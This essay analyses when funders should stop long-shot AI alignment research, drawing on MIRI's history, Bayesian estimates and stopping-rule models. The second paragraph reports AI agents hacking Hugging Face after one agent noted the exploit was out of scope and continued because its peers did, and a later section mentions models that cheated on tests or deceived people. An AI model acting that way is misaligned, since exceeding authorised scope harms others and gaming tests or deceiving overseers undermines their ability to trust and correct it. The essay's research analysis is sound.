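# When to stop a long-shot AI alignment research program

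## What it means to stop a long-shot alignment program

In December 2020 Nate Soares, executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, told supporters that the research MIRI's leaders had cared about most for the previous three years had "largely failed". He wrote in the year-end update that neither he nor MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope left in the work to keep their main efforts on it. Some of the staff left, some moved to other projects, and some stayed to try to rescue the old one.

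The institute works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes a recent failure in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. One agent's output included a note that the exploit was outside its intended scope, but the agent continued because its peers were doing the same. The larger worry is that people might be unable to correct far more capable systems.

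Most alignment work is close to ordinary engineering. According to *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, Arb Research's annual map of the field, more than 500 people work on improving the behavior of existing models by adjusting their outputs, and most of the industry funds this work. The review also covers much smaller efforts to work out the theory first. One of these is agent foundations, which is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents, goals and reasoning are. Its researchers intend it as groundwork for aligning very capable AI.

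A research program, or agenda, is a line of work by one or more people that shares a goal, a set of assumptions and a method. A program is a long shot if its own backers think it unlikely to succeed but very valuable if it does. Karnofsky (2016) gives the usual defense of funding long shots in *Hits-based giving*, an essay for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which was MIRI's largest funder in 2020. He compares a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths with a $1 million grant that has a 90% chance of doing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so a funder who cares about the average should be indifferent between them. He adds that a few successes, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, may make up for a great many failures. He concedes in a footnote that his examples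 may suffer from survivorship bias, since failed projects are harder to count.

This defense makes it harder to decide when to stop. If the backers gave a program a 10% chance at the start, then three years without success is roughly what they expected, and the lack of a result can't by itself show that they were wrong to begin or that they should quit now. Karnofsky's essay is about choosing what to fund. Its working principles contain no stopping rule, which is a condition, stated in advance or applied at review, under which a program ends or loses its funding.

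An organization can stop a program in several ways. In winding down, the organization ends its own support, whether or not individuals continue the work elsewhere. Closing is the most complete form, in which the work itself ends and the team breaks up. Pausing halts the work but keeps what the organization would need to resume it, including the notes and ideally some of the people. Redirecting keeps the team but changes its problem or method. Spinning out moves the team and its problem to a new home with its own funding.

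In practice, an organization may weigh these options against each other. Before MIRI parted with its agent foundations team in June 2024, its leaders considered two alternatives, according to its newsletter (MIRI, 2024). They could give the team a new focus, or make it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which an established charity handles a project's money and legal status. They rejected both and wound the program down, though the researchers planned to continue their work independently.

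### Three grounds for stopping

There are three reasons to stop a program. The idea may be wrong, the team may be unable to carry it out, or the result may come too late to matter. The third depends on the deadline, meaning the uncertain date by which people will have built the systems the result was meant for.

Suppose four mathematicians have spent three years on a method for proving, before an AI system runs, that it will always let its operators switch it off. They have proofs only for toy cases.

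If a colleague shows that the property the researchers want contradicts their own assumptions about how the system learns, more money or better mathematicians won't help. The researchers should close the program and publish the reason, so that nobody else spends years finding it out.

In another version, the idea survives every criticism, but each attempt fails at the same step, in a branch of probability theory that none of the four researchers knows well. The funder could pay for a specialist or pass the problem to a group that has one, and the four could move to work that suits them. If the funder took their failure as a refutation, it would abandon a sound idea because the team lacked the right expertise.

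Or suppose that both the idea and the team are good. They prove one of the lemmas they need each year, twelve remain, and they expect the systems in question to arrive in about six years. Their problem is now time rather than a possible error in the theory. They might narrow the goal to something useful they can finish within six years, or add people if several lemmas can be worked on at once. If neither is possible, they should pause the program and work on something else, leaving the work in good order because it would be worth resuming if the deadline moved later.

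All three versions look the same from outside, as three years without a theorem that matters, and even insiders can struggle to tell them apart. Soares wrote in 2020 that he did not know whether his program had failed because MIRI implemented it poorly, because the underlying theory was flawed, or because the domain was difficult. He also said that the work was moving too slowly for the time he thought was left. The first two causes match grounds for stopping, and so does the slowness. A difficult problem has low tractability, meaning that an added researcher-year (one researcher working full time for one year) produces little progress. Low tractability is a reason to stop only when weighed against the time left or against what those researcher-years could achieve elsewhere.

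The reasons leaders give for stopping a program matter to whoever might pick up the work next. In 2024 MIRI praised its agent foundations team's output but said it was parting ways with the team because it doubted that this type of work would yield significant results in time. A funder who expects to have more time could agree with MIRI and still support the team, but would have much less reason to if MIRI had said the theory was false.

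### Two errors, and who pays for them

A funder can stop a program that would have succeeded or keep funding one that never will. Karnofsky's two grants show how these errors differ in frequency and size. The safe grant saves 500 lives, and the long shot has a one-in-ten chance of saving 5,000. Choosing the safe grant is a mistake only one time in ten, but that mistake means 4,500 fewer lives saved. Choosing the long shot is a mistake nine times in ten, and each time 500 fewer lives are saved. Weighted by their odds, both losses come to 450 lives. A funder who counts how often long shots fail but forgets how much a rare success is worth will stop too many of them.

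Stopping too early mostly hurts people who will never find out, because they won't know what the program would have discovered. If alignment matters as much as its backers believe, nearly everyone would have benefited from safer AI. The field also loses knowledge when a team breaks up, since much of what a small theory group knows is probably unwritten.

A program that runs too long loses whatever the same people and money would have achieved in their best other use. This loss is also hard to see, because the better project often doesn't exist yet and has nobody to argue for it. MIRI's leaders faced this problem in 2020. Many of them, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory, but trying to rescue it would have taken time away from looking for a better plan. Donors lose out as well, as do younger researchers who build their skills around a method that leads nowhere. The deadline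 makes all of this worse, because nobody can make up the lost years afterwards.

Stopping a program can take jobs and research time from its researchers, whether or not the decision is right. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski wrote that MIRI had eliminated his team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. Much of his research time in the first half of that year had gone to the decision process, and then to applying for grants and looking for work. Reviewing whether to stop a program takes time from research even if the program continues.

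The people who decide usually bear little of the harm from stopping too early or too late, and their own incentives can push them toward either mistake. Leaders who have staked their reputations on a program dislike announcing that it failed. They may also give weight to sunk costs, the money, time or reputation already spent that no decision can recover. Psychologists have studied this habit in experiments. Funders can instead be tempted to quit early if they mind how they look, because Karnofsky expects outsiders to see a funder of long shots as overconfident and underinformed.

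### Why the ordinary signals are weak

A company with a bad product finds out from its customers. A program like MIRI's gets no such feedback, because nobody buys a theory about AI systems that don't yet exist. Alignment work inside AI companies does have customers, but sales show only that a model is pleasant to use today, not whether the alignment method will hold for a much more capable one. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes the criticism that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise".

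Milestones are scarce as well. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts alignment with the pursuit of general intelligence, where researchers can make progress against benchmarks without a full theory of intelligence. Alignment depends more on conceptual understanding, which has no comparable benchmark. The field also lacks a shared definition of its goal. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) collects definitions ranging from adherence to human values to doing what a system's designers intended, and the ideals behind them can conflict. Großmann argues that no general solution is possible, but he grants that people can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. A program can therefore write down its own narrow target and measure its progress against it, even if nobody else accepts that target as alignment.

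Experiments could supply a milestone that no one has to agree on in advance, but some theorists say they have no experiments to run. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) argues that the powerful agents he studies don't exist, that building one as a test would be too dangerous, and that current models don't show the behavior he wants to understand. One commenter on his post objects that humans and somewhat agentic AI models do exist, and that a theory that doesn't cover either is unlikely to be right about their successors. Another commenter responds with cases where thought came first, including Turing's machines and Einstein's thought experiments. But physicists and engineers had decades to check those ideas, and the deadline may not leave that long. In the meantime, a theorem shows only that its conclusion follows from its assumptions, not that the assumptions describe any AI that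 people will build.

Expert agreement is a poor substitute for hard evidence. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book on artificial superintelligence (ASI), recalls that scholars long agreed that the Sun went around the Earth, until Galileo's telescope forced them to reconsider. The page warns that with a sufficiently powerful AI, the first hard evidence of a mistake could be fatal. A researcher writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog thinks the field is unlikely to solve the problem adequately in time, and even less likely to know if it has.

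A funder also can't learn much by comparing teams, because there are so few. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts about 620 people working on technical AI safety at 68 active organizations, three of which did agent foundations, with five, two and one people. These figures are one person's estimates from the organizations' websites, and commenters pointed out that they miss researchers outside self-described safety groups, so the true numbers are surely higher. Still, if a team of two gets stuck, there is hardly anyone else whose progress would show whether the cause was the problem or the team.

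The deadline is a guess, and people who agree about everything else in a program can differ over it by decades, so judgments of the program can change a lot. In December 2019 MIRI described its progress as steady, though it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later it concluded that the work had largely failed.

### The basic test

A long-shot program should continue as long as the next year of work is worth more than the best other use of the same people. Past spending doesn't affect this comparison. Low odds of success aren't enough reason to stop, since the other uses may have low odds too. The value of another year includes what it would teach about whether to fund the one after.

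The phrase "best other use" is hard to apply. In 2020 MIRI's leaders lost faith in their own program but said they remained pessimistic about most of the alternatives in the field. They began searching for a new plan, which is a legitimate other use but a hard one to value. The best use also depends on who is choosing. An organization can move its money from mathematics to policy in a single budget, but a mathematician with ten years in one narrow subject can't retrain that fast. The old program may remain the best use of that person's coming year even after the employer has correctly stopped funding it.

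## How far years without a breakthrough should lower the odds

To judge whether another year of work is worth more than its alternatives, a funder needs a rough estimate of that year's chance of success. Bayes' rule shows how much past failure should change that estimate. The funder starts with the odds that the idea is right. For each piece of evidence, the funder multiplies those odds by the chance of seeing that evidence if the idea is right, divided by the chance of seeing it if the idea is wrong.

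In an invented example, a funder gives an approach a 20% chance of being sound, meaning that enough good work on it would solve the problem. Every 10 researcher-years have a 5% chance of producing the solution if the approach is sound, and no chance if it is unsound. A sound approach would then go 100 researcher-years without success about 60% of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself ten times), and an unsound one always would. So 100 researcher-years without success multiply the odds that the approach is sound by 0.6, from 0.25 (1 to 4) to 0.15, which is a probability of 13%. After 200 researcher-years without success, the probability is 8%.

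| Researcher-years without success | Chance that a sound approach would have failed so far | Chance that the approach is sound | Chance that the next 10 researcher-years succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 86% | 18% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 60% | 13% | 0.7% |
| 200 | 36% | 8% | 0.4% |
| 300 | 21% | 5% | 0.3% |

Failure is weak evidence against this long shot because it was always the likely result. Before the work began, the funder should have estimated a 92% chance that 100 researcher-years would produce no breakthrough. Failure by a small team lowers the odds even less. The four mathematicians with the off-switch proof worked only 12 researcher-years over three years, which lowers the odds from 20% to 19%.

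The drop depends heavily on how quickly the backers said a sound approach would succeed. If they had claimed a 20% chance of success per 10 researcher-years instead of 5%, then 100 researcher-years of failure would cut the probability that the approach is sound from 20% to under 3%. Years without a breakthrough therefore barely lower the odds when backers promise little, or promise results only in the distant future.

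The 20% also has to be an estimate from before the work began, or the same failure gets counted twice. If a new donor arrives at 20% after considering the program's stalled history, that estimate already accounts for the lack of progress and shouldn't be lowered for it again.

### What a missing partial result adds

A funder can learn faster by watching for intermediate results, because checking for one well-chosen lemma can shift the odds more than the preceding 100 researcher-years without a breakthrough did. Suppose that after those 100 researcher-years, a certain lemma would be missing 30% of the time if the approach is sound and 80% of the time if it is unsound. If the lemma is missing, its absence multiplies the odds by a further 30/80, and the 13% falls to about 5%. If the lemma has been proved, the 13% rises to about 34%.

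Proving a lemma doesn't change the odds, though, if any competent team could prove it whether or not the approach works. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014) warns in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* that a single sub-question may account for essentially all of a problem's difficulty, so progress on the others helps very little. A team can therefore report steady progress for years by proving only the easy lemmas. The funder and the team also need to agree on the 30% and the 80% beforehand, since backers can easily say afterwards that they never expected the lemma so soon.

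### Count effort, not years

Ten years of work by three researchers is 30 researcher-years, which lowers the funder's estimate from 20% to 18% if there is no breakthrough. With thirty researchers, the same decade is 300 researcher-years and lowers the estimate from 20% to 5%. Knowing only that a decade of work has failed is therefore not enough to tell how far the estimate should fall.

Mathematics has the longest record of open problems, and it shows how little a problem's age can mean. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website, and AI systems have recently solved a number of them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the early ones they solved as low-hanging fruit. One of these, problem 397, turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.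 In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that solutions are scattered across the literature, so it can be very hard to find out whether a problem is open or was solved decades ago and almost forgotten.

Even careful lists of problems resolved with AI can include ones that had already been solved. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) reviews 717 open-problem records from papers that used AI, and it dates the oldest problem it lists as fully resolved to 1913. That problem is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Trygve Nagell proved in 1948, so the AI work was probably a new or machine-checked proof of a known result.

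*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure, had been forgotten until the website revived them, and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques. Fifty years of being open was hardly any evidence that these were difficult. Adamczewski and Bloom then tested five AI systems, each with a budget of $300 per problem, on the 68 open problems that Bloom thought most interesting and difficult. Mathematicians had worked a great deal on most of them. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 3%, and the rest scored zero. The systems had to write every proof in a form that a computer can check, which may have hidden some of their ability. Still, they failed on nearly all of these problems, as one would expect if past effort, rather than age, indicates difficulty.

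Researcher-years are harder to count than calendar years. *How hard a problem is alignment*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, estimates researcher-years for several large problems, using rough figures from language models. One is the P versus NP question, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. It has been open for 55 years, and the post puts the effort spent on it at 3,000 to 6,000 person-years. Rocketry up to the end of the Apollo program took 69 years, which is not much longer. But it took about 3.5 million person-years, at least five hundred times as much work.

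Most forecasts from history count calendar years rather than effort. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) examined 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, of which mathematicians had settled 60. The simplest model that fit was a constant 1% chance of proof each year. But Hisano and Sornette doubted that the data could support any firm conclusion, mainly because the number of mathematicians had grown so much. They found that the rate of new conjectures grew about 2% a year, close to the growth rate of the world's population. If effort on an old conjecture grows at that rate too, more than half of a century's work falls in its last 35 years.

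They also forecast a 41% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024, but they seem to have forgotten to update for the years that had passed without a proof. A chance of 1% a year gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the question, to 2024. By 2012, 41 of those years had passed, and the same rate gives only about 11% for the remaining twelve.

### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

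The invented example assumes we know how quickly a sound approach would succeed: a 5% chance of a breakthrough per 10 researcher-years. For most long shots, nobody knows this. Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician then at Oxford, wrote about problems whose difficulty people can't guess even to the nearest factor of ten. As a rough test, he suggests counting a problem as one of these if no single tenfold range has more than a 30% chance of containing its true difficulty.

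One simple model assumes that a problem has a fixed but unknown difficulty *D*, and that people solve it once they have spent *D* on it. The model spreads belief evenly over orders of magnitude, so *D* is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 1,000 and 10,000. If *x* and *y* are the lowest and highest plausible difficulties, the chance of success by the time people have spent *z* is log(*y*/*x*) divided into log(*z*/*x*), or log(*z*/*x*)/log(*y*/*x*). If they have spent *z* without success, they can rule out every difficulty below *z* and spread their belief over the rest. The chance that one more unit of effort succeeds is then 1/(*z* ln(*y*/*z*)).

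Suppose a problem would take between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years to solve, with each order of magnitude equally likely, and the first 100 have not solved it. Doubling the effort covers about 0.3 of the three remaining orders of magnitude, so it has about a 10% chance of success. If the first 1,000 have not solved it, two orders of magnitude remain and doubling has about a 15% chance. But that doubling takes 1,000 more researcher-years instead of 100, so each one adds less than a sixth as much to the chance of success. Whether either doubling is worthwhile depends on the value of success and on the alternatives. The deadline can also rule one out, since a team of five would need twenty years to supply the next 100 researcher-years.

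The upper limit in this model is a guess, and raising it to a million researcher-years lowers the chance of success to 7.5% for doubling from 100 and 10% for doubling from 1,000. Cotton-Barratt also describes a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. Under it, every doubling has the same chance of success, and the chance from one more unit of effort is a constant divided by *z*. Both versions assume the problem is solvable, but he notes that some problems will turn out to be impossible. If the funder starts with an even chance that no solution exists, doubling from 100 succeeds about 4% of the time and doubling from 1,000 about 5%. The chance per doubling barely changes as effort accumulates, while each doubling takes more effort than the last.

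These results differ greatly from those of the fixed-rate example, where the approach would have less than a 0.2% chance of being sound after 1,000 researcher-years. They differ because that example assumes the funder knows how fast a sound approach should work, so a long failure nearly refutes the approach. When the funder doesn't know this, a long failure mostly shows that quick success was never available.

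The economist Nicholas Wu's model in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) falls between these two. In it, a person works on a problem that may be easy or hard, using approaches that may each be valid or flawed, and can't observe the problem's difficulty or the approaches' validity. For a single approach to a problem of known difficulty, his formula for the chance that the approach is still valid is the one behind the table above. When the difficulty is unknown, failure may be due to a flawed approach or a hard problem.

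Suppose the approach still has a 20% chance of being sound, but if it is, its chance of success per 10 researcher-years is equally likely to be 5% or 0.5%. After 200 researcher-years without success, the approach has a 14% chance of being sound, compared with 8% if the rate were known to be 5%. But the chance of success in the next 10 researcher-years is about 0.24%, compared with 0.4%, because a sound approach that has not yet succeeded probably has the slower rate. A program's backers can therefore believe in the idea almost as much as they did at the start and still have a much weaker case for next year's budget.

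Wu also finds a reason to return to abandoned approaches. Every approach faces the same underlying difficulty, so when a second approach fails too, the problem is more likely to be hard and the first approach is less likely to be flawed. In his model, the best plan alternates between trying new approaches and returning to old ones, whereas someone who knew the difficulty would never go back. The effect is tiny with long-shot numbers like those above, where a hundred fruitless researcher-years on a second approach raise the first one's chance of being sound from 16.2% to 16.3%.

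### Where the arithmetic can mislead

All of these calculations count every researcher-year equally, which is wrong for theoretical work, where a few people may do nearly all of the work that could have succeeded. If only 20 of the 100 researcher-years in the first example came from people able to find the solution, the failure lowers the chance that the approach is sound from 20% to 18%, not to 13%. The case for paying the same team to continue can still be weaker, because unless the funder can now find better people, the next 100 researcher-years will also contain only 20 useful ones. Their chance of success is then about 2%, compared with 5% under the original figures.

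Failed attempts may also teach people something, in which case the odds of success should rise with effort. Suppose an approach has a 20% chance of being sound. If it is sound, it has a 1% chance of success in its first 10 researcher-years, 2% in the next 10, and so on up to 10%, because each failure rules something out. After 100 researcher-years without success, the chance that the approach is sound has dropped to 12%. Yet the next 10 researcher-years, with an 11% chance of success if the approach is sound, are nearly seven times as likely to succeed as the first 10 were. A team that wants credit for this should be able to say what its failures ruled out. For example, researchers on P versus NP have proved that three general styles of argument can't settle the question, so nobody needs to spend more years on them. A team that can only say it "learned a lot" may be right, but outsiders can't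 check.

Progress in a field can also depend on a tool that doesn't exist yet. Until it does, sound and unsound approaches fail alike, so the failures are almost no evidence of what will happen once the tool arrives. Adamczewski and Bloom give three examples of famous Erdős problems that AI recently solved after mathematicians had written numerous papers on them. The best known is the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Decades of failure did not mean that the problem was beyond reach. However, the AI *disproved* the conjecture, which makes it an awkward example for anyone who wants to draw a hopeful lesson. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge also presented a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, another old and famous problem, and credited Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with finding it. People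 had spent years trying to prove these two false statements, and their long failure was a correct sign that the proofs would not succeed.

A program that is waiting for a tool is a candidate for pausing if its leaders can name the tool. The hope that something will turn up applies equally to every stalled program, so it isn't a reason to favor any of them.

People take their starting odds from a selected sample of cases. A 2010 *New Scientist* article put the chance of settling P versus NP by 2024 at roughly 50%, using 18 problems that mathematicians had already solved. Leaving out unsolved problems makes problems look easier than they are. Lists of famous conjectures make them look harder. Hisano and Sornette suspect that their data are missing many conjectures that people proved within a few years or decades, because a conjecture has to resist proof for a while to become famous. Programs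 that come up for review are selected in a similar way, since the ones that succeeded quickly never needed a decision about whether to stop.

Reported successes alone don't give a success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom cite Terence Tao's complaint that people announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures. Even when the number of attempts is known, the success rate can be misleading. In one project, an AI system screened 700 Erdős conjectures that Bloom's site labeled open, and the team reported 13 results. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that 13 in 700 is not a success rate, because the system found some of the 13 solutions in the literature and nobody had checked that all 700 conjectures were open. To estimate a base rate for theoretical alignment programs, a funder would need a list of every such program, including those that people quietly dropped.

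### What alignment researchers have concluded from slow progress

The best-known disagreement is between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, a theorist who founded the Alignment Research Center. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano writes that Yudkowsky seems confident that alignment is hard largely because of his own experience working on it, which Christiano thinks is poor evidence. He argues that society had spent very little effort on the problem, and that MIRI would probably fail to make significant progress on most problems that established research fields routinely solve. MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for corrigibility, the property that lets people correct an AI system or shut it down, but Christiano did not think this showed that corrigibility was unworkable.

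His argument can be restated with Bayes' rule. If MIRI would have failed 95% of the time even on a version of the problem that a mature field could solve, then its failure lowers a 50% chance that the problem is solvable to only 49%. This result depends on the 95% estimate, and people who think more highly of MIRI's researchers would choose a lower one. Like any argument that a team couldn't have succeeded, this one is a reason to put more or different people on the problem, but a poor reason to fund MIRI's next attempt.

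Christiano also accuses Yudkowsky of sliding from "this won't be solved easily" to "this won't be solved", and of dismissing a line of research because one version of it failed, even though future researchers can choose other versions. But he thinks people mostly don't know how easy or hard alignment is. He also agrees with Yudkowsky that scientists in other fields often choose problems just within their reach, whereas alignment researchers chose theirs because it was important, and nobody has made sure that it is solvable. Success rates from ordinary science are therefore probably too high a starting point for estimating the odds of solving alignment.

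A second disagreement is about which past effort should count. *How hard a problem is alignment* estimates that people have put between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years into AI safety since 2001, and guesses that the field is 10 to 20% of the way to a solution. It suggests that anyone who puts alignment in a class with P versus NP probably believes that most of this work won't help control AI systems much smarter than people, and that the solution needs some abstract advance that only a few researchers are pursuing. If they are right, the world has hardly tried to solve the problem, and the lack of a solution is weak evidence that it is hard. Their pessimism then has to rest on arguments about the problem itself, which may be good, rather than on years of slow progress.

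Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that the problem increasingly looks solvable, even though several earlier models, trained heavily by trial and error, cheated on their tests or deceived people. His evidence comes from language models, and Yudkowsky and others doubt that it will carry over to much more capable systems. But if he is right and, as Wu assumes, the difficulty is common to every approach, agent foundations researchers can no longer blame their slow progress on a hard problem. In that case, their years without a breakthrough should count more heavily against their approach.

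## When the next year of work is no longer worth its cost

To decide when to stop the program in the invented example, a funder also needs to estimate what the researchers could achieve on the best alternative. Suppose 10 researcher-years on the alternative have a 0.4% chance of producing the same benefit. If the program's approach is sound, the same effort has a 5% chance of success, so the program is at least as good as the alternative while the approach has at least an 8% chance of being sound (5% of 8% is 0.4%). Continued failure lowers that chance from 20% to 8% after about 206 researcher-years, and the funder should stop then.

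If the money would otherwise fund other alignment work, the size of the benefit doesn't affect when to stop, because it is the same for both uses. A backer therefore can't defend the program by pointing out how much is at stake in alignment. The stopping point does depend heavily on the 0.4% estimate for the other use. If that use is worth 0.8%, the program should stop after about 53 researcher-years, and if it is worth 0.2%, after about 350. Few funders could estimate this figure to within a factor of two, so they may learn more by studying the alternatives than by refining their estimate of the program's odds.

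In this example, the funder only has to consider the next 10 researcher-years. All of the benefit comes from a single breakthrough, and each failure makes that breakthrough less likely. If the next 10 researcher-years aren't worth their cost, the 10 after them are worth even less, so later work can't make up for the loss. If they are worth their cost, the funder should pay for them and then reassess.

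Looking only one step ahead isn't enough when the odds can rise. In the earlier example, failures teach people something, so the approach's chance of success rises with effort. The first 10 researcher-years have a 0.2% chance of success, half that of the alternative, so a funder who looked no further would never begin. But the first 100 researcher-years together have almost a 9% chance, compared with 4% for the alternative.

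A test can also raise the odds that an approach is sound. Suppose the original program has failed for 210 researcher-years, and the approach has a 7.8% chance of being sound. The team could try to prove a lemma, with a 70% chance of success if the approach is sound and a 20% chance if it isn't. Overall, there is a 24% chance of a proof, which would raise the chance that the approach is sound to 23% and justify many more years of work. Without a deadline, the attempt is worthwhile even if it takes 40 researcher-years. Similarly, an oil company may pay for a seismic survey of a site where it currently expects a well to lose money.

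### What a deadline does to the stopping point

A team of five would take 41 years to complete 206 researcher-years, and an alignment result may be useless by then. Suppose AI developers would need five years to put a result to use, and the deadline has a 10% chance of arriving each year. A result found today would have a 59% chance of being in time (0.9⁵). To match the other use, the approach would need a 13.5% chance of being sound instead of 8%, and the program should stop after about 91 researcher-years.

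| Chance each year that the deadline arrives | Chance that a result is in time | Lowest chance of being sound that justifies more work | Stopping point in researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 8% | 206 |
| 5% | 77% | 10% | 151 |
| 10% | 59% | 13.5% | 91 |
| 15% | 44% | 18% | 25 |
| 20% | 33% | 24% | never start |

A team of five would need 18 years to complete even 91 researcher-years of work, and there is only a 15% chance that the deadline is that far away. A small team's failures alone will therefore rarely justify stopping. A funder's good reason for stopping it will usually be a failed test, a better alternative, or a change in the forecast.

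These figures are based on the assumption that the deadline doesn't affect the other use, which is reasonable for work that people can apply at once, such as testing a model before its release. If the other use also needed five years, the 59% would reduce the value of both equally and the stopping point would go back to 206. If it needed eight, the deadline would reduce its value more than the old program's, and the old program should then continue to about 270.

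In a related economic model by Carnehl and Schneider (2021), a person with limited time to solve a problem divides effort between a risky first idea and a search for alternatives. After finding an alternative, the person still has to turn it into a solution, and the chance of doing so in time shrinks as the deadline approaches. The person may therefore return to the first idea after leaving it, as in Wu's model, but here because time is short.

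Carnehl and Schneider also find that a person who wants to finish fast puts off exploring alternatives, which lowers the overall chance of success. A funder who needs a solution by the deadline but gains little from having it early has less reason to put this off, and should look for alternatives while there is still time to develop one.

### When the alternative is another long shot

McCardle, Tsetlin and Winkler (2018), in *When to Abandon a Research Project and Search for a New One*, asked how long a firm should work on an uncertain project if its only alternative is to search for another. Their summary on the business school INSEAD's website, *When to Abandon an Unresolved Project*, reports that the best time to stop depends on how quickly the firm can find new projects and how quickly its projects usually succeed. It hardly depends on the probability of success, as long as that probability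 is below about 50%.

This seems to contradict the invented example. With the other use fixed at 0.4% and no deadline, a program that starts at 10% should stop after 48 researcher-years, and one that starts at 40% should stop after 397. The results could differ because the firm's alternative is a new project with similar odds, whereas the example's alternative stays at 0.4% however promising the program is.

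A simplified version of the firm's problem makes it possible to check. Suppose that a funder who drops a project spends *s* researcher-years finding another, and that every project has the same starting chance *p* of being sound and the same success rate *λ* if it is. The funder wants a breakthrough for as few researcher-years as possible, and there is no deadline. The best amount of effort *T* to spend on each project before dropping it then satisfies

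*e*^(*λT*) = 1 + *λT* + *λs*/(1 − *p*).

The starting chance, *p*, matters only through 1/(1 − *p*), which is 1.1 when *p* is 10% and only 1.25 when *p* is 20%. It reaches 2 at 50% and rises steeply after that. In the table below, *λ* is the example's 5% per 10 researcher-years, and *s* is 128 researcher-years, the value at which both versions give the same result for a program that starts at 20%.

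| Starting chance that the approach is sound | Stopping point if the other use is fixed at 0.4% | Stopping point if the other use is finding a similar project |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | never start | 192 |
| 10% | 48 | 196 |
| 20% | 206 | 206 |
| 40% | 397 | 232 |

Lowering the odds of every project has little effect on when to stop, because it makes the current project and its replacement less attractive by nearly the same proportion. The time needed to find a replacement has a much larger effect. For projects that start at 20% odds, the stopping point is about 110 researcher-years if a replacement takes 30 researcher-years to find, and about 290 if it takes 300.

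Which version fits depends on what the funder would otherwise do with the money. A funder who backs only theoretical long shots is in a position close to the firm's, so doubts about whether such work ever succeeds are a poor reason to drop one program for another. If the alternative is AI policy or testing current models, the funder should give those doubts full weight. The cancellation also fails if the current program is worse than its likely replacements. If a funder learns that the program started at 5% while new ones start at 20%, the funder should drop it at once, because its next 10 researcher-years have at most a 0.25% chance of success and a search for something better is worth about 0.4%.

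*Learning When to Quit* (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2018) offers some evidence on how these decisions turn out in a field with quicker feedback, the development of internet standards. It estimates that 60% of proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force were good enough to publish, but that only a third of those survived review. If good ideas fail that often where a community reads and criticizes every draft, alignment theory may be losing some too, although the two fields differ too much to assume the same fraction applies.

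Ganglmair and colleagues also simulated two ways of paying for research. Subsidies increased output more, but prizes did better once the comparison included the value of what the researchers could have done instead. A long-shot alignment program usually depends on grants, which resemble subsidies, because few theorists could afford to work for years in the hope of a prize. Its funder therefore has to consider what else the researchers could be doing, which they would have to consider themselves if they were working for a prize.

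### Keeping one person on

Once a team breaks up, anyone who wants to resume its work first has to rebuild its unwritten knowledge. The analysis so far has left this out by assuming that the funder can stop at no cost and reverse the decision at any time. Economists call the value of keeping open the choice to continue "option value."

Suppose 10 researcher-years of work by a five-person team now have a 0.2% chance of success, while the same amount of work elsewhere has a 0.4% chance. The funder thinks there is a 25% chance that a particular event in the next five years, such as an agreement among governments to slow AI development, will make the program worth resuming. If the team has disbanded by then, new people will need 20 researcher-years to relearn what it knew.

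Keeping all five researchers for the five years lowers the chance of the benefit by 0.5 percentage points, because each of the 25 researcher-years achieves half of what it could elsewhere. Closing the program lowers it by an expected 0.2 points, because there is a one-in-four chance of having to spend 20 researcher-years relearning what the team knew. If one researcher stays and can preserve that knowledge, the loss is only 0.1 points, so keeping one researcher is better than keeping all five or closing the program.

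The result is sensitive to its assumptions, however. Closing is cheaper if the chance of resuming is below 12.5%. If one person can preserve only half of the knowledge, keeping that person costs the same as closing. Half may be optimistic, because a lone theorist has nobody to catch mistakes and may leave for a better job. Paying the team to write up its methods and failed attempts before it leaves would also save some of the knowledge, without relying on anyone to stay.

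Option value can also become an excuse for keeping stalled programs going. A funder who keeps one person on each of twenty such programs is paying for twenty researchers. As with pausing to wait for a tool, the funder should be able to name the event that would justify restarting the program, and here should also be able to give its rough probability. The argument for keeping someone on is stronger when the program's knowledge would be expensive to rebuild.

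### The short forecasts of late 2026

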